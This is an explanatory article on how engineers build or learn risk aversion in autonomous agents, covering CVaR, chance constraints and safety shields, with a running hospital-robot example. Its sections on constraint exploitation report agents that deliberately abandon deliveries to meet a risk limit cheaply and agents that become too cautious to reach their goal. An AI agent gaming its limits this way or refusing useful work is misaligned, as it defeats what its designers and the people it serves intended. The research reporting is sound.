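# Hard-Coded and Learned Risk Aversion in Safety-Critical Agents

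## What is a risk attitude, and where does a machine get one?

A risk attitude is how an agent weighs a chance of bad outcomes against a better average outcome. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment with limited human supervision, such as a self-driving car, a robot that carries medicines around a hospital, or a language model that can book flights or run code. These systems act under uncertainty all the time, so each has some attitude to risk, even if nobody intended it. Engineers can write the attitude in as a formula or a limit, or fit it to what people do, prefer and say.

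*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates risk attitudes with two diners. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Only the mediocre one takes reservations, and both diners put the chance of getting a table at the fashionable one at one half. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books a table at the mediocre one. Since they agree about the food and the odds, they must differ in how heavily they weigh the prospect of a failed evening.

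A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome and would make Nate's choice, which has the better average. Kate is risk-averse, so she accepts a worse average to make a bad outcome less likely or less severe. Most people are risk-averse too. In the lottery experiments by the economists Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. Machines are risk-neutral by default.

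### Why the ordinary learning machine is risk-neutral

A machine's default risk attitude comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical score. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Each step under a policy earns a reward or incurs a cost (a cost is a reward with a minus sign, and engineers use whichever is handier), and these add up to a total for the run. Because the world is partly random, the same policy can give a low total on one run and a high one on the next, so each policy has a distribution of total cost.

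To rank policies, a training algorithm needs one number for each, and the standard choice is the mean total reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy, τ is one run and G is that run's total reward. The mean is practical because the average over a batch of sample runs estimates it without bias. But two policies with the same mean get the same rank, however different their worst runs are. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, warns that a policy chosen this way can do well on average and still be highly unreliable. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) lists medical treatment, finance and transport among the fields where the mean doesn't capture what people need.

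### A robot with two routes

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicines by either of two routes. The long route always costs 10, in a unit that combines time, wear and damage. The short route runs through a busy corridor. It costs 5 unless the robot hits somebody, which happens with probability 0.02 and costs 155.

The short route averages 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 155 = 8, so a risk-neutral robot takes it. A reasonable argument for this choice is that over fifty trips the long route totals 500 and the short one about 400, including the one expected collision. A hospital that looks only at yearly totals would choose the short route, but a patient at risk of being hit in the corridor might prefer the long one.

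To get a different choice out of the robot, the designer has to change the number it minimises. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, define a risk measure as any function that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The mean is one. Another, very common in this field, is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR: the average outcome among the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the short route's outcomes consists of all the collisions, which make up 2% of the probability, plus 8% of ordinary trips to fill the tenth. The CVaR is therefore

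(0.02 × 155 + 0.08 × 5) / 0.1 = 35.

The long route scores 10 under any α, because it has no bad cases. A robot that minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 compares 35 with 10 and takes the long route.

The fraction α, the risk level, works as a dial. At α = 1 the worst fraction is everything, and CVaR is just the average, 8. As α shrinks towards zero it becomes the worst case, 155. In between, for this robot, it equals 5 + 3/α, which passes 10 at α = 0.6. So this robot needs only mild risk aversion to leave the corridor. (Smaller α means more caution here; some papers number the dial the other way.)

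CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means it satisfies four axioms. If one cost is never higher than another in any outcome, its risk score is not higher either. Adding a fixed cost raises the score by that amount. Doubling every cost doubles the score. Finally, the score for two uncertain costs combined is never higher than the sum of their separate scores, which is consistent with the usual advice to diversify.

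### Three things that look like caution

Someone watching the robot take the long route cannot tell why. Risk aversion is one of three possible explanations, and the other two are compatible with perfect risk neutrality.

The designer may simply have set a high penalty for harm. If a collision counts as 300 instead of 155, the short route averages 10.9, and a robot that compares only averages avoids it. The two routes' averages are equal when a collision counts as 255. Much of the driving literature handles safety this way. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes some formulas with a collision penalty set by hand and others with a penalty that grows with the speed of impact. It notes that these formulas penalise only actual collisions, so a drive full of near misses scores the same as a careful one.

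A penalty for harm implies a tolerated rate of harm. Knox and colleagues calculated that rate by finding the crash probability at which a reward function rates the risky option and the safe one equally. For the hospital robot, 5 + 150p = 10 gives p = 1/30, so a collision penalty of 155 allows the robot to hit somebody on one trip in thirty, as long as the penalty for the detour is 10. They did the equivalent calculation for published self-driving research, with leaving the car parked as the safe option. Nine reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of them scored a drive that crashes halfway above not driving at all. Even the strictest of the nine would have favored driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, whose crash rate they roughly estimated. One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison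 is unfair, and all of them predate mid-2021. They still illustrate well how hard it is to tell from a penalty's size alone how much risk it allows.

The collision penalties were lenient because a learner that crashes constantly at first will, under a realistic penalty, learn that standing still is safest and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but not that it justifies a low penalty. They suggest starting the learner with a better policy, or raising the collision weight gradually during training until it reaches its true value. They call the quantity they measured risk tolerance, which is reasonable in everyday speech. Strictly, though, an agent trained on these reward functions maximizes its average reward, so the error is in the size of the collision penalty rather than in the agent's attitude to risk.

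The robot also takes the long route if its estimate of the collision probability is pessimistic. If its software puts the chance of a collision at 4% instead of 2%, the short route averages 11. Such pessimism can be a mistake or a deliberate margin where data are scarce. People behave similarly when they do not know the odds. Singh and colleagues recall the Ellsberg paradox, in which people offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to an urn with an unknown mixture, and still prefer the known urn when the prize moves to black. No single estimate of the second urn's mixture explains both choices. Decision theorists call this ambiguity aversion and distinguish it from risk aversion, which can arise even when the odds are known.

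The remaining case is risk aversion proper. The robot correctly estimates how severe and how likely a failure is, and computes that the short route is better on average, but still takes the long one because of how its objective treats the worst outcomes.

The last two are closely related. Singh and colleagues rely on a theorem that every coherent risk measure equals an ordinary average taken under the worst of a set of distorted probabilities. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the distortion can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten. If the robot's 2% becomes 20%, the average is 0.2 × 155 + 0.8 × 5, which is again 35. In this choice, then, the CVaR robot behaves exactly like a risk-neutral robot that overestimates the probability of danger tenfold.

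They differ in how they respond to new information. A log of ten thousand trips with two hundred collisions should bring an inflated estimate back to 2%, and the robot back to the corridor, but it would not change α. If a hospital finds its robot too slow, the remedy therefore depends on which of the three explanations holds. Better data will correct a bad estimate. If the price is wrong, people need to argue about what an injury is worth, and if α is wrong, about how much average performance to give up for protection against bad days.

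### Curved utility, or extra weight on the worst cases

Risk aversion proper comes in two forms, and philosophers have studied the difference more than engineers have. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* illustrates it with two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something.

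Alice fits the traditional theory, expected utility. Each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, so her utility curve flattens as money increases. She still takes an average, but of utility rather than dollars. The robot's equivalent would be to weight larger total costs more than proportionally. If each total is squared, for instance, the long route scores 100 and the short one 505.

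Bob's risk aversion needs a different model. Buchak starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible gain over it, weighted by r(p), a function of the probability p of getting that gain. With r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. With r(p) = p², Bob values the coin flip at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25, well below the sure $50. For the robot, the same function gives the short route a cost of 155 − 0.98² × 150, or about 10.9, just enough to make it choose the long route. CVaR, like r, leaves the costs unchanged and puts more weight on the worst of them. For Buchak, r describes how a person pursues what they want when they cannot be sure of getting it, and is distinct from both their beliefs about the world and their desires for particular outcomes.

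One could shrug and model Bob with a curve as well. For a single choice that works. Across several choices it breaks down, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) shows with two results. The older is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Write u for utility and cancel the common terms, and the first preference requires

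0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m),

while the second requires the reverse. No curve of any shape satisfies both.

The other result, the economist Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, should worry engineers more. If a person with a flattening curve would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. A curve fitted to mild caution about small stakes therefore produces absurd caution about large ones. If designers tune a robot's curve on scuffed walls and late deliveries, the robot could become too cautious to be useful when the stakes include injuries.

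The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes objections to giving bad cases extra weight. An agent that does so may abandon a plan halfway through without learning anything new, or refuse free information. Many decision theorists conclude that Bob is irrational. Whether he is matters less for a machine that has to act on his behalf or predict him in traffic, because the machine first needs a model that fits him.

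Engineers have formulas for both. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) divides the methods into exponential utility, which is a curve; tail measures such as CVaR; and penalties on variance, which discourage spread in general. A variance penalty would count against the short route, which has a standard deviation of 21, but not the long route, which has a standard deviation of zero. Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential approach, the earliest of the three, in 1972, but its risk parameter has no direct meaning in terms of variance, and the numbers can grow unmanageably large.

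In general, none of these formulas can be reproduced by changing the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked whether a designer could make an ordinary average-maximising agent risk-averse by rewriting the reward for each step. They proved that this cannot reproduce the standard risk-averse curves over the total. With a squared cost, for example, two steps that cost 5 each make a total of 10, whose square is 100, but the squares of the separate steps add up to only 50. The agent needs to know the cost it has already accumulated, and an ordinary per-step reward does not carry that information. The proof covers every conceivable run and assumes that the agent discounts each future step by a factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all practical systems satisfy. In some particular environments a designer can find rewards that work, but only with detailed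 knowledge of the environment, and they stop working elsewhere. So raising the collision penalty may imitate risk aversion in one corridor without giving the robot a risk attitude that carries over to other environments.

### Designed rules and human judgments

A designed risk rule is an objective, limit or filter that designers or regulators fix in advance. It might require the agent to minimise CVaR at α = 0.1, cap the probability of a named accident, or block dangerous actions. A learned risk attitude comes from people's behaviour or opinions. For example, software can infer a person's goals from how they steer a robot, or a developer can train a language model towards the answers raters prefer when comparing two.

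Few real systems have a risk attitude that is purely hard-coded or purely learned. Somebody chose α = 0.1, presumably after looking at what the robot did at 0.05 and 0.2. When Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had designed the reward functions in their driving papers, eight teams replied, and all eight had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the learned behaviour satisfied them. Formulas that look designed therefore contain a good deal of unrecorded human judgment. Learned attitudes also depend on design, because someone decides whose choices count, what the raters see, how to word the question and which model the data must fit. Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning rewards assume the kind of per-step reward that cannot express risk aversion. If such a method is trained on Kate's choices, her caution may come out as an exaggerated dislike of the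 fashionable restaurant. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) deliberately mixes the two approaches, combining a risk-sensitive objective with human feedback that may be faulty.

The useful comparison is therefore between the parts of a system that somebody fixed and the parts it learned from data, and there are four tests for comparing them. The first is conservatism, meaning how much speed, reward or usefulness the agent gives up to reduce possible harm. The hospital robot on the long route gives up an average of 2 units a trip, and the hospital may or may not think the reduction in possible harm is worth that.

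The test of wrong labels is how the agent behaves when its inputs are bad, such as when raters misjudged the danger or a designer wrote 2% where the truth was 6%. Auditability is whether an outsider, such as a regulator or an accident investigator, can establish how cautious the agent is without relying on the maker's claims. A written α is easy to find, but its presence does not prove that the robot follows it.

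The remaining test, legitimacy, is about who may set the risk attitude. Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents among the people with a stake in how a car drives, and they found no established method for measuring how well a reward function serves these groups. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a choice for AI assistants between a proxy, which copies its user's risk attitude, and an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. In the hospital, the person who walks into the robot's path is usually neither its user nor its developer.

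## How do designers build caution into an agent?

Designers mostly use three methods. They can have the agent minimise CVaR instead of its average cost. They can keep minimising average cost but add a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a specified bad event to stay below a limit δ. Or they can install a safety shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated safety rule. Any of these can make the hospital robot take the long route, but changing the severity of the harm or the number of trips affects each method differently.

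### Minimising the worst cases

The obvious way to compute CVaR is to sort the costs and average the worst fraction. This is awkward during training, because every change to the policy changes which runs are the worst. Most algorithms therefore use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which replaces the sorting with a search for a threshold q:

CVaR_α(C) = minimum over q of { q + E[max(C − q, 0)] / α }

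C is the uncertain total cost and E stands for the average. The formula adds the threshold q to the average overshoot beyond it, multiplied by 1/α. On the short route with α = 0.1 and q = 5, the robot overshoots by 150 on 2% of trips, which averages to 3 over all trips, so the score is 5 + 3/0.1 = 35. A threshold of 10 gives 39 and a threshold of 0 gives 80. The minimum is 35, which equals the average cost of the worst tenth of trips, and the best q is the cost at which that worst tenth begins.

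Once q is fixed, the only uncertain term is an ordinary average, which reinforcement learning can handle, so an algorithm can adjust q and the policy together. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a paper on offsetting financial risk with neural networks, trains one of its traders this way, with q as one more parameter to learn. But at α = 0.1, about nine runs in ten never pass the threshold, so they add nothing to the overshoot. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, list inefficient use of samples as a known weakness of methods that adjust a policy directly for CVaR.

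*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) gives the exact rule for the distorted probabilities behind CVaR. Every possible run gets a weight between 0 and 1/α, the weights must average 1, and CVaR is the average result under the weights that are worst for the agent. At α = 0.6 the largest weight is 1.67, which raises the robot's collision probability from one in fifty to one in thirty. The CVaR robot switches routes at this α because one in thirty is the break-even rate for a risk-neutral robot.

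The same rule explains why CVaR gives some protection against a faulty simulator. If the real corridor is up to 1/α times as dangerous as the simulated one, the weights already account for the difference. Foffano and colleagues apply this in training by steering a diffusion model, which turns random noise into whole simulated runs, towards runs that go badly for the current policy. In simulated robot tasks with altered physics, agents trained on these runs performed better than agents trained with the existing robust methods they compared.

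### Keeping a running total

The problem is more complicated when the robot chooses a route more than once. Suppose it makes two deliveries in a shift, and on 5% of shifts a lift fails during the first delivery and adds 30 to the cost, whichever route the robot takes. The designer wants the lowest CVaR of the shift's total cost at α = 0.1. The best threshold is 20, which covers the cost of two long routes.

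If the lift works, the robot has spent 10 after the first delivery and has 10 left, so it takes the long route again. If the lift fails, it has spent 40 and is past the threshold. Every further unit of cost then adds equally to the overshoot, so the robot compares average costs, 8 against 10, and goes through the corridor. This plan scores 34, while taking the long route every time scores 35.

So an agent following the best policy by this measure stops being cautious after a bad start. The right action at the corridor door depends on the shift's cost so far as well as the robot's position. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that ordinary planning methods work again if the agent also tracks one number, either its running cost or, equivalently, its remaining budget.

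In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent gets no feedback until the run ends, which makes learning slow. Muni and colleagues instead penalize each step for the overshoot it adds, without changing which policy is best. They tested this on a simulated robot crossing a grid, with a penalty of 1 for each step, 10 for each crater, and noise that sometimes pushes the robot off course. One training run produces policies for every risk level α, and they examined levels from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and between 0.6 and 0.5 it switched from a short corridor to a longer route. The map was small enough to store a value for every combination of square and budget. Muni and colleagues expect the method to extend to neural networks but have not tested that.

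An older family of methods tracks a changing risk level instead of a running cost. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a small counterexample to this approach. Agents that start at risk levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same tracked level, 0.5, but each needs a different action there, so no single policy based on the state and tracked level can be right for all three.

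### One score for the episode, or one at every step

Researchers call the CVaR of a whole episode a static risk measure. A nested measure applies CVaR at every step, to the loss at that step plus the score of everything after it. After the lift failure, a robot with a nested measure evaluates the second delivery afresh, compares 35 with 10 and stays out of the corridor.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) tests for the difference by checking whether new information can change how risky the agent considers one option relative to another. Under a static measure, it can. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging* makes this change precise by citing a 2016 result by Godin that, under technical conditions, an agent that minimises static CVaR acts as though its α varied over time. In the lift example, α starts at 0.1 and becomes 1 if the lift fails and about 0.05 if it works.

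The nested robot looks preferable for the people in the corridor, since a broken lift is no reason to expose them to more danger. But nested measures are in general more cautious than static ones, sometimes by a wide margin. If the robot uses the corridor for ten trips in a row and α = 0.1, a nested measure multiplies the collision probability by ten on every trip. This amounts to assuming two collisions in ten trips, and the score is 350. The static measure is computed from the worst tenth of ten-trip days, which average about 1.2 collisions, and the score is about 226.

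*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) presents a method for training on preference labels. It uses a nested measure despite this extra conservatism because the measure needs only the current state. Muni and colleagues prefer the static measure because a nested score need not match the tail of the total outcome, and the resulting policies are hard to interpret and often too cautious. A hospital manager can understand a static score such as "the average cost of our worst tenth of shifts", but a nested score over ten trips has no equally simple description.

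A less obvious weakness of the static measure is that its caution depends on the length of an episode, which somebody has to choose. Over one trip, α = 0.1 keeps the robot out of the corridor. Over a thousand trips, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the CVaR is lower for always using the corridor (about 9,200) than for never using it (10,000). A robot that minimises the CVaR of its yearly total could therefore behave almost like a risk-neutral one, even though α = 0.1 looks cautious.

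For machines that run indefinitely, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, measure risk over a single operating period, such as one day, once the system has settled into a steady pattern. Their algorithm learns from one continuous stream of experience. In tests on replacing worn machines and running an energy store, it came closer to the best achievable conditional value at risk than an existing method. Their proof guarantees only a locally best policy, and only if learning gets close enough to one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish scattered bad days from consecutive ones, a difference that might matter a lot to a hospital short of spare robots.

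### Capping the probability of harm

A chance constraint leaves the agent's objective alone and restricts which policies it may use. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write it as

P(total safety cost ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where d is a safety budget and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. If any collision exceeds the budget, the corridor's 2% breaks a limit of δ = 0.01 and satisfies a limit of δ = 0.05. Under the looser limit the robot goes back to comparing averages and takes the corridor.

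Even δ = 0.01 doesn't always keep the robot out of the corridor. If the robot may choose at random, it can toss a coin before each trip and take the corridor half the time. Its collision probability is then exactly 1%, and its average cost falls from 10 to 9. A designer who wants every route the robot actually takes to meet the limit must either specify that or forbid random policies.

The limit also doesn't account for severity. In a second hypothetical corridor, the robot hits someone on only one trip in a thousand, but the collision costs 3,005 because the people there are frail. The average cost is 8 in both corridors. A limit of δ = 0.01 forbids the first and allows the second, although a collision in the second costs nearly twenty times as much. CVaR at α = 0.1 doesn't distinguish the corridors, because it averages over the worst tenth of trips and equals 35 for both. At α = 0.001,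 it is 155 for the first and 3,005 for the second.

Designers also have to choose what period the risk limit covers. A robot with a 2% chance of collision on each trip has about a 64% chance of at least one collision over 50 trips (1 − 0.98^50). If it used up a 5% allowance on every trip, the chance would be about 92%. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) distinguishes stagewise constraints, which limit the risk of the next step, from mission-wide ones, which limit the risk of the whole run.

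Engineers have usually turned a mission-wide risk limit into limits for each stage by using Boole's inequality, under which the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the risk over 50 trips below 5%, they would allow each trip 0.1%. This equal split is safe but stricter than necessary. It rules out the corridor altogether, whereas the mission-wide limit would allow two corridor trips out of the 50, with a combined risk of just under 4%. An equal split cannot work for a robot with no fixed end date, because any constant risk per trip eventually makes a failure almost certain.

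#### Limits on average cost

Safe reinforcement learning more commonly limits the average safety cost, because averages are much easier to compute with. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit is risk-neutral about safety. A rare catastrophe counts the same as frequent scrapes with the same average cost, so the limit would not distinguish between the two corridors.

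A limit on the average safety cost can still enforce a chance constraint if it is strict enough. If the average is at most δ times the budget, the probability of exceeding the budget is at most δ. Lu and Yi measured how much this substitution loses on a simulated power grid, where an agent charges and discharges a battery and the safety cost is the severity of overloaded lines. With δ set at 0.15 and perfect knowledge of the grid, the best policy earned 4.464 under the chance constraint and 4.455 under the average limit, a loss of 0.2%.

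The larger difference was in the amount of data each method needed. With 1,500 samples for every combination of situation and action, Lu and Yi's method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. The average-limit method returned none at 10,000 samples or fewer. Lu and Yi's method subtracts each step's safety cost from the remaining budget, rounds against the agent, and computes the probability that the budget will run out. The comparison counts against average limits only when they are used in place of a chance constraint, since designers who care about the average itself would set a looser limit.

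Other designers put the limit on CVaR. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) require the average safety cost of the worst episodes to stay below a ceiling. Their algorithm penalizes safety cost, raising the penalty weight when recent bad episodes exceed the ceiling and lowering it when they do not, so designers don't have to guess a collision penalty in advance. The algorithm had the lowest average safety cost on seven of ten simulated robot tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, counting one tie.

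The extra caution did not always help. In a task where a simple robot circles inside boundaries, Keswani and colleagues' agent received a reward of 47 at a safety cost of 19, while an older agent with a limit on average cost received a reward of 70 at a safety cost of 4.

#### Agents that give up

A risk limit can also make an agent uselessly cautious. McCarthy and colleagues trained an agent with a CVaR limit in a maze much like the hospital, with a short path that usually carries a small penalty but occasionally a disastrous one, and a long path with a fixed, acceptable penalty. When the disaster was rare enough, the agent took neither path and never reached the goal. They attribute this to timid exploration, which made the agent overestimate the long path's penalty. When they made it explore optimistically, favouring actions that might turn out better than its estimates, it found the long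 path, so they did not need to loosen the risk limit.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area in at least 60% of runs, at the lowest average cost. The standard method met these requirements by deliberately abandoning some deliveries, because a run that stays near the start has almost no cost. On a map with a risky slit and a long detour, its failed runs had an average cost of 0.68, compared with 16.23 for its successful runs.

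The hospital robot could exploit a limit in the same way. Suppose δ = 0.05 covers every failed delivery, whether the robot collides or never sets out, and skipping a delivery carries no penalty. The robot could use the corridor and skip about 3% of its deliveries while staying within the limit, because it would still complete about 95% of them (0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.95).

Schmid and colleagues fix this by minimising the cost of successful runs only, so that a low-cost failure brings no benefit. On the same map, successful runs then cost 14.31 and failed ones 6.75, because the robot now failed while attempting risky manoeuvres. They consider this closer to what people expect of a risk-taking controller. It might be worse for a hospital, since an undelivered medicine is usually easier to put right than an injured patient. The problem seems to be that both count as the same failure, and a separate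 limit for each would suit the hospital better than either version.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield works on individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, introduced the approach for learning agents in 2018 and illustrates each step with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. An agent has to learn to save energy by choosing when to open the valve.

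The designers first write a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. In this example, the tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They then write a simplified model of the environment that covers only what matters for safety. It includes the limits on the flows but not the heater's energy use, which the agent can learn.

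An algorithm uses these two ingredients to construct a game between the agent and an environment that acts as harmfully to the agent as the model permits. It marks every state that breaks the specification, then repeatedly marks states from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent did, until it finds no more. An action is safe if it always leads to an unmarked state. For the tank, the game had 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate would add 6 litres, so opening the valve at any higher level could lead to an overflow.

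The last step is to connect the shield to the agent, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews two ways to do it. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The pre-shield leaves the decision with the agent but needs a learning algorithm that can exclude forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm, but it can confuse learning if the agent credits its own rejected action with the reward that the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues reduced this confusion by having the agent rank several actions, so that the shield could pick the highest-ranked safe one. They also warned that an agent trained behind a shield may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

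Whether a strict shield blocks the hospital corridor depends on the model. If people in the model can step out faster than the robot can stop, the shield forbids entering the corridor because a collision is possible, whether the real frequency is one trip in fifty or one in a million. But if the robot can move slowly enough to always stop in time, the shield would let it through at that speed. A planner using CVaR or chance constraints could also choose that option, but only if the designer had included it as a route with its own cost. A shield doesn't need this because it checks every action and allows any that is safe under the model.

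#### What the experiments found

In small experiments in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated car driving around a block, the water tank, a version of Pac-Man, and a robot on grids with walls and a moving obstacle. Computing a shield took less than seven seconds in each case. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The shielded Pac-Man cleared its maze from the first episode. On the grid with the moving obstacle, though, only one of the four shielded versions found the best path. That version ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield overruled it.

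Könighofer and colleagues ran a more revealing test with a simulated delivery drone in the wind. Because absolute safety is often unrealistic outdoors, they used probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the agent could afterwards still keep the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps at or below a threshold ε. The unshielded drone learned a short, narrow path close to a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the drone flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them, and it learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone. With ε = 0, it flew all the way round the buildings and earned less. In this test, a moderate limit therefore improved both safety and performance.

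A probabilistic shield can limit the risk of each action without limiting the total risk, much as a per-trip limit can fail to limit the risk of a whole mission. The shield evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, a risky action that fails 10% of the time, and a required total risk of at most 10%. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because it assumes the agent will take no further risks. An agent that takes the action every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. A shield that tracks past risks would prevent this, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they count past risks even when those risks didn't lead to failure.

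The review also describes other limitations. A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, so it cannot help if a camera misidentifies a patient as a curtain. Current methods handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Keeping an agent away from danger can also deprive it of experience it needs to learn its task. If no safe action exists, the designer has to provide a fallback, such as braking or landing, or relax the specification.

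A robot can satisfy a shield that enforces "never collide" by never moving. The agent's reward, or a further rule such as a delivery deadline, has to make it do useful work.

### Where the numbers come from

Designers have to choose α, δ or the specification with little guidance from the research. Muni and colleagues try risk levels from 0.01 to 1 and recommend none. Keswani and colleagues compare 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They use the same cost ceiling of 25 for all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, although the costs come from speeding in some and from hazards or boundaries in others. In a driving simulator, they set a ceiling of 0.1, which they say aims for almost no collisions, and none of the methods they tested met it. An agent that failed two runs in five would meet Schmid and colleagues' 60% requirement.

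None of these papers justifies its numbers with injury rates, law or the views of the people at risk. They demonstrate algorithms, and almost any number will do for that. The best-founded advice comes from Könighofer and colleagues, who suggest that a probabilistic shield look ahead for the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. They give no comparable advice for ε. A hospital looking for a defensible α would not find one in these papers, but they are too few to show how often the field as a whole justifies its settings.

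A designer may not even know whether a higher risk level makes an agent more or less cautious, because researchers use opposite conventions. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) call levels of 0.9 and above risk-averse, because their level is the share of cases left out of the average. For Muni and colleagues, 0.9 is close to risk-neutral. McCarthy and colleagues use both conventions in the same paper. An engineer who copied a value from one codebase into another could reverse its meaning without causing an error message.

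A more practical approach is to translate α into a rate of harm that people can argue about. In the hospital, the detour adds a penalty of 5 and a collision adds 150, so the robot takes the corridor whenever the collision probability is below α/30. At α = 0.1, the robot accepts up to one collision in 300 trips, which most hospitals would find unacceptable. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the designer would need α = 0.0003.

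Values of α that small make CVaR hard to estimate. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in a CVaR estimate is at most the typical error in the estimated costs divided by the square root of α. This limit is about 3 times the typical error at α = 0.1 and about 58 times at α = 0.0003. Chance constraints also require more data when the safety margin is small. In Lu and Yi's analysis, the number of samples needed to certify that a policy is safe grows with the inverse square of its margin below δ, so halving the margin takes four times as many samples. For very rare harms, it may be easier to raise the collision penalty or use a shield than to push α towards zero.

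Specifications are often easier to justify, because many come from physical facts or existing rules, such as a tank's 100-litre capacity or the law against running a red light. "Do not hit anyone" needs no defence, but the designer still has to judge how suddenly a person might step out of a doorway and build that into the model behind the rule. The shield lets the robot drive too fast to stop if the model underestimates how suddenly people appear, and keeps it out of the corridor if the model overestimates this.

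## How is a risk attitude learned from human choices?

A hospital that cannot justify α = 0.1 could instead learn from how its own staff steer the robot, since they weigh speed against collisions every day. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a person's goals from their actions. The standard version assumes that the person is risk-neutral. Learning a risk attitude requires dropping that assumption and inferring from the same choices both what the person dislikes and how they weigh the chance of it happening.

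### Learning from what people do

Singh and colleagues assume that the person minimises an unknown coherent risk measure. Such a measure is the largest average loss over a set of reweighted probabilities, so learning the measure means learning the set. The set contains only the true probabilities if the person is risk-neutral, and every possible reweighting if they consider only the worst case. The algorithm starts with every possible reweighting and removes those that the person's choices rule out.

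Suppose a nurse steers the hospital robot, and the software knows the costs. At first, her set could include any collision probability from 0 to 1. She then takes the corridor when the long route costs 10. If her set included a collision probability above one in thirty, the corridor would have scored above 10 and she would have taken the long route, so the software rules out everything above one in thirty. Later, a new door cuts the cost of the long route to 9, and she still takes the corridor, which lowers the upper limit to 2.7%. When another change cuts the cost to 8.5, she takes the long route, so her set must reach at least 2.3%. Since the true probability is 2%, her α is between 0.75 and 0.86.

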